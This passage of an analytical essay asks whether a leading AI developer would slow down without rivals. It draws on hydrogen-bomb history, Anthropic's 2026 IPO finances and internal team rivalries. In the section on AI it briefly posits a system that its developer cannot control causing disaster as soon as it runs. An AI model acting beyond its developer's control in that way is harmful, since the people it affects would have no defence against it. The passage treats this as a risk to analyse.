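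By this account, Truman did not ask how soon the Russians could do it or what the United States would lose by waiting. Many of the government's advisers could not have told him. Bundy reports that George Kennan, who ran policy planning at the State Department, never knew how many atomic bombs the country had or how powerful they were. Moscow, however, knew that the Americans had only nine bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 56 in 1948, according to a summary of Holloway's book by Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995).

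#### Klaus Fuchs

Moscow knew this through its spy Klaus Fuchs, who had also attended a secret conference on the Super at Los Alamos in April 1946, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (1990). Fuchs confessed in London four days before Truman's announcement.

Bundy thinks the confession came too late to influence Truman, though it would have mattered if he had been leaning the other way. But it did affect the argument afterwards. Wellerstein and Geist (2017), in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, describe how supporters of the Super, such as Edward Teller, felt vindicated because the Soviet Union might now be racing ahead with stolen plans.

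The plans were poor because American work in 1946 centred on a design that later proved unworkable. The hydrogen bomb became practical only in 1951, when Teller and Stanislaw Ulam thought of using the radiation from an atomic bomb to compress a separate container of fusion fuel. Hans Bethe, a physicist who had opposed the crash programme, argued in 1952 that Fuchs's information was useless or misleading. Teller replied that Fuchs himself had worked on a version of the radiation idea. A 1995 review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books supports Bethe. The book found that the ideas from the 1946 meeting had misled the Soviet scientists, and found no evidence of later leaks about the hydrogen bomb.

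### The tests of 1952 to 1955

| Date | Country and test | Yield | What it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | United States, Mike | over 10 megatons | First test of the Teller–Ulam design; 80 tons, too heavy to use as a weapon |
| November 1952 | United States, King | 500 kilotons | Large atomic bomb without fusion |
| 12 August 1953 | Soviet Union, Sloika ("layer cake") | 400 kilotons | Layers of uranium and fusion fuel; small enough for an aircraft |
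| 1 March 1954 | United States, Bravo | 15 megatons | Teller–Ulam design that could readily be adapted for aircraft |
| 22 November 1955 | Soviet Union, RDS-37 | 1.6 megatons | First Soviet test of a design like Teller and Ulam's |

The length of the American lead depends on which tests one compares. The Sloika came nine months after Mike, and Wellerstein and Geist note that the Soviet Union briefly looked as if it might be ahead, because its device could be used as a weapon and Mike could not. American scientists then analysed the fallout and concluded that the Sloika did not use the Teller–Ulam design. *Sakharov's H-bomb* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 1990) compares Mike with RDS-37, a gap of three years. The gap between Bravo and RDS-37, the first American and Soviet versions suited to aircraft, was almost 21 months.

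### York's argument that the United States could have waited

York tested the decision by imagining that the United States had taken the committee's advice and the Soviet Union had ignored the American example. In both of his scenarios, the United States keeps improving its atomic bombs and tests King in 1952 or earlier. When the Soviet Union tests the Sloika in August 1953, its largest bomb only matches the largest American one in size. The United States sees from the fallout that the bomb involved fusion and starts its own crash programme.

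In York's worst plausible case, the Soviet Union would still have tested a true hydrogen bomb in November 1955. If the American programme had taken as long as it did in reality, the United States would have carried out its Mike test about five months later, in April 1956. York thought the programme would probably have been quicker, because by 1953 the Americans would have had better computers and the results of the boosting tests. He put the likely date between September 1955 and April 1956. He argued that a few months either way would have made little difference, since building a large number of weapons takes far longer and the Americans had more capacity to do it.

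In his most probable case, the Soviet test comes only in 1957 or 1958, after the American one. He thought Soviet scientists would have needed longer without Mike, because the test had shown them that a much better design existed and its fallout might have given them clues.

Later evidence changes parts of this account. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), Holloway says that Soviet leaders didn't know how powerful Mike was, and that their scientists weren't even sure it was a fusion bomb. The American tests of 1954, including Bravo, seem to have prompted the Soviet breakthrough. The scientists got no clue to the design from the fallout, but they could tell from the yields that the Americans had probably found something better. This supports York's broader point, since without an American hydrogen bomb programme there would have been no Bravo.

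The Sloika is harder to fit into York's most probable case, because he assumed that the Soviet Union would have been stuck at a few hundred kilotons until it found the new design. But Wellerstein and Geist report that by August 1955 it had a larger Sloika ready to test, with a predicted yield of 1.8 megatons. It never tested that version, which needed about four times as much nuclear explosive as RDS-37. Still, in York's scenario the Soviet Union might have had a few megaton bombs in 1955, before the Americans had any, without needing a new idea.

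York's case then depends on how useful the older atomic bombs would have remained. The area a bomb destroys grows roughly with the two-thirds power of its yield, so a 10-megaton bomb destroys about as much area as seven bombs the size of King. Holloway puts the American stock in 1953 at about 1,000 atomic bombs with a total yield of about 70 megatons. If they were all the same size, they could have destroyed as much area as about 37 bombs of 10 megatons. That was enough to answer a Soviet attack with enormous destruction. But Holloway also cites a later study by a Russian weapons laboratory, which concluded that the 1953 stock would not have enabled the United States to win a war, while by 1957 its hydrogen bombs could have turned the Soviet Union into a radioactive desert. The atomic stock therefore met York's standard, which was deterrence, but did not satisfy those who wanted to be able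 to win a war.

Bundy accepts York's technical case but not his political one. In Bundy's view, Truman would have suffered severe political damage if he had held back and the Soviet Union had then appeared to achieve a breakthrough, even one with little military value. A leader may therefore hurry because of how its own public would react to a rival's success.

### The test ban that nobody proposed

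Bundy criticizes Truman for seeing only two choices, to build the bomb or to renounce it. The United States could instead have proposed that neither country test a hydrogen bomb. Nobody could be sure that a hydrogen bomb worked without testing it. The Americans had detected the Soviet test of August 1949 from outside the country, so such an agreement would have needed no inspectors on Soviet territory. Both sides could have continued their theoretical work.

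This was close to what Fermi and Rabi had suggested, but Bundy found no record that anyone asked them to elaborate. Secrecy kept the question from people who might have developed the idea, and those who knew about it had split into two camps. In early 1952 Vannevar Bush, who had overseen American science during the war, urged the Secretary of State to act before the first test, but by then the programme had too much support.

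The United States could have negotiated for more than a year without delaying its programme, because the first American experiment that such a ban might have stopped took place in the spring of 1951. Bundy doesn't claim that Stalin would have agreed. The ban would have left the Soviet Union far behind in atomic bombs, and Stalin had already rejected an American plan for international control, which he suspected was meant to preserve the American monopoly.

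### What Moscow would have done

Andrei Sakharov, who designed the Sloika, wrote in his *Memoirs* (1990) that Stalin and the men around him already understood what the weapon could do, and that nothing would have dissuaded them from building it. He thought they would have taken an American pause for a trick or a sign of weakness. According to Amok Dispatch's summary of Holloway's book, Holloway also doubts that Stalin would have matched American restraint.

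The Soviet archives complicate the account of the timing. Holloway says in the interview with the Atomic Heritage Foundation that information from Fuchs led the Soviet Union to set up two research groups in 1948. In the summer of 1949, its physicists advised Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the nuclear programme, to go ahead with a hydrogen bomb. Beria was busy with the first atomic test and did nothing, even in the months after it succeeded. When Truman's announcement appeared in American newspapers, Beria immediately asked for draft orders, and Stalin signed them before the end of February 1950. Beria's covering letter said that the bomb would be difficult and expensive, but that the Soviet Union needed it because its enemy would have it.

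Sakharov and Holloway are probably right that the Soviet Union would eventually have built a hydrogen bomb. Research had begun, and Beria already had the recommendation. But Truman's announcement seems to have determined when the full programme started. No one knows how long Beria would otherwise have waited. A delay of a year or two would have helped York's case considerably and left more time for a test ban, perhaps until after Stalin's death in March 1953.

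### Comparing the two decisions

| | Dreadnought | Hydrogen bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Was a rival near? | Several navies had similar plans, but none finished such a ship until October 1909 | Soviet scientists had been working on it since 1948; their comparable test came three years after Mike |
| Did the leader know? | It knew of foreign designs, but later overestimated German building | It had little information and assumed that the Russians could do it |
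| Would waiting have cost the lead? | Probably not, though Britain would have had a shorter head start | Probably not; in York's worst plausible case the United States tests about five months later |
| Did the leader stay ahead? | Yes, by a smaller margin | Yes; the Soviet stock was still only about a tenth of the American one in the mid-1950s |

Both leaders were right that a rival would eventually have the new technology, so p in the formula was high. They were much less careful about F, the harm from coming second. Britain had the shipyards to catch up, as it had done with Warrior, and the United States had its atomic bombs. Such a lead should make waiting safe, yet both leaders treated a rival's ability to build the technology as reason enough to go first.

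These two cases do not show that leaders usually undercut their own lead, since the cases are famous because the leaders did so. Britain's earlier policy is evidence against it. For decades its navy, which had the most to lose, let others introduce new kinds of warship first. This worked because new warships took years to build and other navies could learn of them before they were finished.

### What carries over to AI

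Followers learn from the leader's example in AI, as they did with the hydrogen bomb. Truman's announcement started the full Soviet programme, and Soviet scientists learned from the yields of the 1954 American tests that a better design existed. OpenAI's o1 helped DeepSeek by proving that reasoning models worked. An AI leader that fears a follower and so introduces a new method may cause that follower to adopt it.

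Britain's old battleships and America's atomic bombs lost value when something better appeared. An AI leader's main asset is its chips, which are more like Britain's shipyards than its ships because they can usually train the next kind of model as well as the last. The leader can therefore more easily let a rival go first and then catch up, which is a reason to wait. But it also gives up less by going first, so the reluctance Arrow described is weaker.

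Timing and detection are much less favourable to waiting in AI than they were with the hydrogen bomb. York's argument depends on the United States detecting the Sloika from its fallout and then having time to respond before the Soviet Union could build many bombs. Training a new AI model produces nothing like fallout, and once the model exists, its owner can run many copies within days. An AI leader that waited for proof of a rival's success might have only weeks to respond. A test ban like the one Bundy describes would need another sign that outsiders could observe, such as a very large concentration of chips.

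The most important difference is who bears the danger. Dreadnought endangered Britain's enemies. The hydrogen bomb did some harm to its makers and to bystanders. Minutes of the General Advisory Committee record a test that yielded 14 megatons instead of the expected two to eight and raised "very serious problems" with fallout. That test was evidently Bravo, whose fallout reached inhabited Pacific islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. But the catastrophe that people feared would happen only if a government decided to use the bombs.

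Some dangers from AI also depend on a decision to use it. A state might break into a rival's computers with an AI system that it fully controls, and the rival could use a similar system to find and repair the weaknesses first. Truman's reasoning fits that case fairly well, but it does not fit a system that its own developer cannot control. Such a system could cause a disaster as soon as the developer runs it, whether or not a rival has one. An American hydrogen bomb could deter the Soviet Union from using its own, but a second uncontrolled AI system would not protect against the first.

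## Revenue and investor pressure on a leader

A leader that feared no rival would still have bills to pay, the largest of them for computing power. AI companies order computing power long before they know how much they will sell. Anthropic usually books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. It has to guess how big it will be by then, and if it has planned for fast growth, slowing down becomes expensive.

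Anthropic acknowledged in the prospectus for its share offering that slower growth than it expects could leave it short of cash and raise the risk of default, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Most of its revenue depends on how much customers use its models, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) adds that five customers provide about a quarter of its revenue, and that many customers could cut their spending at any time.

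### What a six-month delay costs

Suppose a company's revenue is running at 40 a year and tripling every year, and that its contracts oblige it to pay 60 over the next 12 months. If revenue grows smoothly, the year brings in

40 × (3 − 1) / ln 3 ≈ 73

which leaves a surplus of 13. Now suppose the company holds back its next model for safety tests, and revenue stays at 40 a year for six months before growth resumes. The first half of the year brings in 20 and the second about 27, or 47 in total. The surplus of 13 has become a shortfall of 13.

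| Length of the stall | Revenue over the year | After paying 60 | Yearly rate at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73 | +13 | 120 |
| 2 months | 61 | +1 | 100 |
| 3 months | 57 | −3 | 91 |
| 6 months | 47 | −13 | 69 |
| 12 months | 40 | −20 | 40 |

A stall of a little over two months is enough to use up the surplus. After a six-month stall, the company enters the next year with revenue 42% lower than it had planned, and it has probably already signed that year's contracts. Even without a stall, if revenue only doubled over the year, the company would bring in 58 and fall short by 2.

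The example gives the company no savings and assumes that a safety delay stops growth completely. Both assumptions are too gloomy for Anthropic.

### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's prospectus, filed in October 2026, gave outsiders an unusually detailed view of an AI developer's finances. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that OpenAI has also filed for an offering, but confidentially. Outsiders therefore cannot check its revenue, cash burn and contracts in the same way.

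The annual and half-year figures below come from Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. The third-quarter figures come from The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The third-quarter results are unaudited (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue*, 2026).

| Period | Revenue | Operating loss |
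|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $0.39 billion | $2.98 billion |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | $8.06 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | $0.69 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | $0.57 billion |

*Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts Anthropic's free cash flow for the first half of 2026 at about $3.45 billion, after capital spending. The company's third-quarter loss includes a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations, without which it would have made an operating profit. Anthropic also spent $5 billion on short-term computing power, at a much higher price than it pays under its long contracts, because customers wanted more than it could supply.

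Anthropic's future bills are far larger. In an amended filing of 2 November, it put its purchase and lease commitments at $895.4 billion, or 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Of this, $69.8 billion is due within 12 months. EconoTimes reports another $150 billion to $175 billion of expected payments beyond the $895.4 billion. Tully had earlier counted $630 billion for seven contracts and reported that Anthropic cannot cancel 70% of that amount.

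Tom's Hardware estimates that the five contracts with the largest stated amounts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver everything. The yearly figures below follow its method of spreading each contract evenly over its term, except that SpaceXAI's is at the full monthly rate.

| Supplier | Total | Per year | Can Anthropic cancel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI | up to $120.5 billion | $37 billion | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
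| Broadcom | $161.2 billion | $32 billion | Only after a default |
| Google | at least $114.5 billion | $16 billion | Only if Google breaches the contract |
| Amazon | at least $110 billion | $11 billion | Only if Amazon breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | $7 billion | Only if Microsoft breaches it or doesn't deliver |

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was running at $68 billion a year, and it needs to grow by about half just to cover these five contracts. Anthropic could drop the most expensive one, with SpaceXAI, which would cut the bill to $66 billion a year. Giving up that computing power would also be a form of pacing.

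Anthropic also has a large reserve. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and raised roughly another $105 billion by selling shares in November. If its revenue never grew again and it kept all five contracts, they would cost $35 billion a year more than it earned. Its combined $237 billion could cover that gap for more than six years. If revenue fell by half, the money would last about three and a half years. Staff, sales costs and smaller contracts would shorten both periods, but a six-month delay would not by itself bring Anthropic close to default.

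### Last year's capability at a discount

A follower can put pressure on a leader's income without being close behind. Once it matches a capability the leader had last year, it can sell that capability cheaply, and the leader can no longer charge a high price for it. The length of the lead therefore also determines how long a new capability earns a premium.

Suppose a new model earns the leader 100 a month until a competitor matches it, and 20 a month after that. The nearest follower is seven months behind, and the leader normally releases a new model every six months, so it always earns 100. If it skips one release, it earns 100 for seven months and 20 for the next five. Its income for the year falls from 1,200 to 800. With a lead of 12 months, the same delay would have cost it nothing.

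Anthropic earned more than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. A six-month pause would not necessarily cost it that much revenue, because many customers would keep using the existing Claude if there were no newer one. How many left would depend on what rivals offered.

Alternatives to Claude are getting cheaper. Moonshot sells Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models handled more than half of the text traffic in August, up from 13% in April. Nearly two-thirds of the spending still went to Anthropic. Cheap models had taken over much of the routine work, but customers kept paying more for Claude.

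Yeni Şafak also cites data from Morningstar, an investment research firm, in which the price of processing text with AI fell by 97%, from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in late 2026, or roughly sevenfold each year. Part of the fall may reflect customers switching to smaller models, so any one capability may not be getting cheaper that quickly. The leading companies have cut prices too. OpenAI made a fivefold cut in July, and Anthropic reduced the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September.

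Falling prices need not reduce a company's revenue if usage grows fast enough. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier, and Morningstar's Malik Ahmed Khan thinks that if usage keeps growing at its current rate, even a 90% price cut would not reduce total spending on AI. A leader that stopped improving its models would get less of that growth, because customers could find equally good models elsewhere.

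If every follower disappeared, this pressure would go with them, but the compute contracts would remain.

### What shareholders can demand

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after a sale at $83 a share that raised $81.3 billion, the largest public offering on record. They opened at $111.50, which valued the company at around $2 trillion. Even the offer price implied a value of about $1.5 trillion, counting staff options and restricted shares, or 22 times revenue at the third-quarter rate. If the shares eventually trade at five times revenue, Anthropic will need revenue of $300 billion a year to support that value, more than four times the third-quarter rate. David Hsu of the Wharton business school told CBS News, in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, that Anthropic was asking investors "to fund a race to more autonomous AI".

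The new shareholders have little power to insist on speed. The seven founders together hold 50.1% of the votes, so the public shareholders could not outvote them if the founders wanted to slow down. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company elects four of the seven directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also describes a legal duty to balance shareholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI.

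Investors can still make a slowdown painful by selling their shares. Growth fell from 145% in the second quarter to 45% in the third, and Yeni Şafak counts slower growth among the reasons that the expected valuation fell from $2 trillion in August to about $1.5 trillion in October. A lower share price makes it more expensive to raise money for the next round of chips. It also reduces the wealth of the many employees who hold shares or options, which may make them easier for a competitor to hire.

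Some of Anthropic's investors are also its suppliers. Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that bought $26 billion of shares privately alongside the public offering, and Amazon has invested at least $13 billion. A slowdown would reduce both their sales of computing power to Anthropic and the value of their shares. Anthropic says that most of its non-voting shares belong to such partners, which limits their formal influence, but it depends on them for the chips it runs on.

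### Money as a source of patience

A dominant leader could keep profiting from its existing models while it waited, because no competitor could undercut its high prices. Income from other businesses can also let a developer wait. Google's advertising revenue meant it could afford to hold back its chatbots before 2022, whereas Anthropic gets nearly all of its revenue from AI.

Anthropic's accounts suggest that revenue from existing models could pay for slower research. In the first half of 2026, the company had $16.3 billion in revenue and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that 66 cents of each dollar of revenue remained after serving costs, partner fees and marketing. That is about $10.8 billion, and the computing power for training, research and internal work cost roughly $5.9 billion. Salaries and other costs took much of the rest, but slower research would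 need less computing power.

Pacing might raise a leader's revenue at first. Serving customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's computing costs in that period, while training, research and internal use took about two-thirds. Anthropic runs its computing power as one shared pool and says that demand exceeds supply. If it moved half of that two-thirds to customers, it could serve more than twice as many requests. But a company that holds back a finished model has already paid to develop it and gives up the premium it would have earned. Commercial pressure may therefore push a company harder to release its models than to start training the next one, at least until followers catch up with what it is selling.

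These arguments show that a leader can wait, but a profitable leader may still prefer to grow, as the estimates for Intel without AMD suggest.

A state-run project can face pressure to move quickly even though it has no customers to lose and cannot go bankrupt in the ordinary way. A government can replace revenue targets with military deadlines or with budgets that depend on quick results. The Manhattan Project sold nothing, yet it did not slow down when its rival disappeared.

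### Why OpenAI postponed its offering

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out taking the company public that year. He called it an "ill-advised moment" and said the company had work to do on safety and alignment, according to *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026). Altman later told reporters that Wall Street's short-term expectations could clash with slowing down for safety, according to Yeniçağ's *OpenAI ne zaman halka arz olacağını açıkladı*.

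OpenAI also had ordinary reasons to delay its IPO. In *Why OpenAI, Anthropic and Oura Have Delayed Their IPOs*, Taube quotes a finance professor who blames volatile markets and high interest rates for the wave of postponements. Yeni Şafak reports that OpenAI wanted to see how the market received Anthropic first. Altman's explanation also made OpenAI look responsible while requiring little of it.

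Altman's remark is evidence that the head of a leading developer expects public shareholders to resist a slowdown. He also said that OpenAI would continue to develop frontier models, so the remark does not show that the company is slowing down. OpenAI already has private investors who want a return.

On the day Anthropic went public, Dario Amodei said that it would pace both training and deployment for as long as safety required, and that the new money strengthened its resolve. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Such a promise is easy to make on the day of a listing. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* offers better evidence, reporting that Anthropic had delayed training a powerful model because of security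 concerns, even as it hurried to meet demand. It did so despite the contracts it had already signed.

A longer slowdown looks less likely. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's prospectus as a refusal to slow down alone. He thinks Anthropic wants the whole industry to slow down together and expects to lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to build better AI. On this view, competition is the main obstacle to a longer slowdown, and lost revenue is one of the ways competition would hurt Anthropic.

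A company like Anthropic can afford a delay of months. To slow down for years, it would have to stop signing contracts that it can pay for only by growing fast, and it would have to stop more than a year before the slowdown began.

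## Competition between teams inside the leading organisation

A leading developer with no rivals and enough money to wait may still hurry because its own teams compete with each other. Computing power, staff, promotions and credit often go to the team that reaches a milestone first, so employees may worry more about other teams than about a foreign company.

### Two teams and one budget

Suppose a company has no competitors and two of its teams are working on its next model. The faster team will get a budget worth 10. Each team can run a long safety test or skip it to save time. Every skipped test causes expected harm of 6, which the teams share equally because an accident would hurt the whole company. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of getting the budget. The table gives team A's payoff first.

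| | Team B tests | Team B skips |
|---|---|---|
| Team A tests | 5 and 5 | −3 and 7 |
| Team A skips | 7 and −3 | −1 and −1 |

Skipping a test raises a team's expected budget by 5 and harms it by 3, so the team gains 2 whatever the other team does. Both teams therefore skip and end up with −1 each, when they could have had 5 each if neither skipped. The company hands out 10 either way, but now suffers harm of 12. With these rules, both teams will skip whenever the budget exceeds the harm from one skipped test.

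The two teams, unlike competing companies, answer to the same management, which can change the rules. If management splits the budget equally in advance, a team that skips gains nothing and loses 3. If it instead charges each team for all the harm it causes, a team that skips gains 5 and loses 6. But management may not want to remove the contest, because the contest also gets the company its model sooner.

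### Los Alamos and Livermore

The United States deliberately set up such a contest in nuclear weapons. Edward Teller and others thought Los Alamos was doing too little to develop a hydrogen bomb. Teller and the physicist Ernest Lawrence argued for a second laboratory, which opened in Livermore, California, on 2 September 1952, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2022). Two months later Los Alamos tested the first hydrogen bomb without Livermore's help, so Teller's complaint looks weak in hindsight.

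Livermore's task was to compete with Los Alamos by pursuing different designs. Its first few designs failed in tests in 1953 and 1954, to the delight of Los Alamos scientists. In 1956 Teller told a naval conference that within five years Livermore could design a one-megaton warhead for a submarine's missile (Bartman, 2023, *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory*). It would have to be less than a tenth the size of any earlier weapon of that power. The Navy deployed Livermore's warhead on its first Polaris missiles in 1960.

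The rivalry between Livermore and Los Alamos lasted for decades. In the late 1980s a Livermore scientist joked to an anthropologist, "The Soviets are the competition, but Los Alamos is the enemy." The two laboratories held more than 50 formal design competitions during the Cold War, according to the National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015). These contests led to much smaller and lighter warheads, which gave the military new ways to use them.

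That is good evidence that internal rivalry can speed up a leader's work, but not that it makes the work less careful. The National Academies credit the same competition with safer detonators and explosives that are less likely to go off in an accident. Each laboratory also had a reason to look for the other's mistakes. Los Alamos showed that a Livermore project, an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear bomb, was not feasible. The contest in the two-team example rewards only speed. If it also rewarded safety, or finding a rival's errors, it could make both teams more careful.

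The Soviet Union was a real competitor throughout, so Livermore's case doesn't show what internal rivalry would do on its own. *Warhead politics*, a thesis on Livermore and Los Alamos, attributes the laboratories' strategies to the military's demand for weapons, Congress's support for competition and an informal rule against duplicating each other's work. Without a Soviet threat, the military's demand and Congress's support would presumably have been weaker.

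### Three armed services and their missiles

The US Army, Navy and Air Force each wanted to control the new long-range missiles. By 1950 they had about 40 types in development. The Defense Secretary brought in K. T. Keller to impose order, and Keller cancelled more than half of them, but after he left in 1953 the number climbed back to about 40. Time reported in 1957 that the Navy's Regulus and the Air Force's Matador had almost the same range, speed and explosive power, and that each cost $200 million to develop.

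In November 1955 the Defense Department approved two missiles with a range of up to 1,500 nautical miles. The Air Force would build Thor, and the Army and Navy would build Jupiter together. The Navy soon withdrew to develop Polaris. In late 1956 Defense Secretary Charles Wilson limited the Army's ground-to-ground missiles to a range of 200 miles, but the Army continued with Jupiter, hoping to regain the longer-range role. In 1957 a committee with a general from each side failed to choose between Thor and Jupiter. After the Soviet launches that autumn, the Defense Secretary ordered both into production.

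The Army held down every Jupiter missile and fired its engine on the ground before flying it. The Air Force had chosen what it called a "maximum risk" programme for its Thor missile, putting an early demonstration ahead of reliability. One of the three companies bidding for the work proposed ground tests before shipping missiles to the launch site, and the Air Force's evaluators called its approach "conservative". The Air Force then brought the flight tests forward by seven months, while a dispute over who should pay for the ground-test stands helped delay the stands by ten months. The results below come from *Findings Resulting from Initial Review of the Ballistic Missile Programs* (1960), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO.

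| To the end of May 1958 | Thor | Jupiter |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles flight-tested | 14 | 8 |
| Exploded on the launch stand | 4 | 0 |
| Flew for the full planned time | 4 | 4 |

The numbers are small, and if both missiles had been equally likely to explode, all four explosions would still have been Thors about one time in seven. But the Air Force accepted a similar risk with a faulty fuel pump used in both missiles. The Army stopped flying Jupiters in February 1958 until it had corrected the fault. It resumed in May and had no more failures of that kind. The Air Force kept flying, and GAO concluded that it could have avoided losing one Thor and one Atlas, a longer-range missile, without delaying its tests.

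Thor looks like the team that skips its test in the two-team example, though GAO blamed the contractors' optimistic schedules and the late test stands, not rivalry with the Army. The Army also had a rival, but it still tested Jupiter. Haste did not clearly help the Air Force, since each Thor needed about four months of work at the launch site, compared with less than one for a Jupiter, and the Thor flight tests ended a year and a half late. Contrary to the example, a team that skips tests may not be faster.

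The effect of rivalry is clearer in the number of projects that survived. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Douglas SM-75/PGM-17A Thor* attributes the simultaneous development of Thor and Jupiter to competition between the services. Cancelling either missile was hard because each had a powerful service behind it. An AI leader that wanted to stop a project might face similar resistance from the team running it. Rivalry also produced Polaris, which weighed a third as much as either missile and used solid fuel that was easier to handle. But Time suggested that the country might have had better missiles sooner if the services had pooled their best plans from the start.

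### Rival teams at technology companies

The Chinese internet company Tencent uses the term "horse racing" for setting teams to build the same product. When Allen Zhang warned its chief executive, Pony Ma, that mobile messaging could destroy the company, teams in Shenzhen, Chengdu and Guangzhou each began building an app, according to IMD, a business school. The Shenzhen team adapted QQ, Tencent's profitable messaging service, while Zhang's small team in Guangzhou built WeChat from scratch. WeChat launched in 2011 and passed a billion users. Tencent's managers let teams compete because they don't know in advance which will make the better product, an employee told the NZ Herald.

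Tencent raced hard against a challenger it feared, even though it was already far ahead in Chinese messaging. Arrow described firms' reluctance to replace their old profits. Tencent's internal contest weakened that reluctance because Zhang's team had no old product to lose, unlike the Shenzhen team, which had QQ to protect.

When Tencent moved into cloud computing and AI in 2018, its managers wanted to end horse racing, the competition between internal teams that had discouraged them from sharing data, ideas and even code. South China Morning Post's *Tencent seeks to kill silo culture that gave it WeChat* reports that the chief operating officer told colleagues that the leaders of different teams had to cooperate.

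Google's two AI research groups, Google Brain in California and DeepMind in London, had developed an internal rivalry, according to The Next Web. On 20 April 2023, Google merged them into Google DeepMind. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that combining their talent and computing power would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI". *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) describes the merger as an attempt to avoid falling behind. Demis Hassabis, who leads the merged group, told staff that it would also help them develop more capable systems safely and responsibly, according to Google DeepMind (2023).

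In the two-team example, merging the teams would remove the reason to rush. But Google merged its teams to go faster, because the two groups split the researchers and chips that a large model needs. While the groups were separate, Google held back its chatbots, so their rivalry did not force early releases.

Meta also had parallel groups, a research laboratory called FAIR and, from 2023, a generative AI product group. In 2025 it put both into a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, with a new team assigned to build its most capable models. Meta was behind the leaders at the time, so the reorganisation is mainly an example of how a follower tries to catch up.

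Leading AI developers may rarely have two teams build rival frontier models, since training both at once would take twice the chips. But teams, including safety researchers, still compete for the company's computing power. If it goes to whoever can show the next advance in capability, safety work is likely to lose out. Jan Leike, who led an OpenAI safety team, complained in 2024 that his team had struggled to get enough computing power.

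### Leaving to found a rival

Employees who disagree with a leader's pace can also leave and compete with it. Teller did something similar within the government when his dissatisfaction with Los Alamos led him to help create Livermore. In a private industry, people who think their employer is too slow can start a rival company if they find investors.

People who think the leader is too careless can also leave and start a rival. The founders of Anthropic left OpenAI and started the company in 2021, partly because of disagreements about safety. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus later displaced GPT-4 as the leading model. Ilya Sutskever similarly left OpenAI and co-founded Safe Superintelligence.

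A leading developer risks losing impatient staff if it slows down and cautious staff if it hurries. Either group may use its knowledge to start a competitor, which then has its own reasons to move fast. A large lead gives limited protection because the founders begin with much of what the leader knows. But they still need chips, so the threat to leave would be weaker if the leader or a government controlled most of the supply.

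### Staff who ask for a slowdown

Employees have also organised to slow AI development. On 28 July 2026, staff of several AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories that day, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). By the start of August it had 1,324, including Sutskever and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Willison, 2026).

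MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) reports that the signatories want the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. They don't ask for an immediate slowdown. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the tools as a way to slow down if necessary.

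The letter puts little pressure on the signatories' employers because it is addressed to Washington. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees had earlier signed a letter that did make demands of their own companies. They wanted the companies to refuse to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing without human oversight, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*. That letter concerned how the military uses AI, not how fast companies develop it.

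"Pacing the Frontier" says that "intense competitive pressure" keeps any company from slowing down alone. If its signatories mean it, many employees of a leader without rivals would support a slower pace, including some of its most senior scientists. This is the best evidence in the letter for the argument that a single leader would take care, but it is a statement about what people would do in a situation they have never faced.

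### Which pressure has been stronger

So far, the people inside leading organisations who wanted speed have usually prevailed. Supporters of the hydrogen bomb got their programme and a second laboratory, despite the objections of the government's scientific advisers. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, then reinstated him within days after most of the staff threatened to leave. The record may exaggerate how often advocates of speed prevail, because a new company or laboratory is much more visible than a safety team quietly persuading managers to delay a model.

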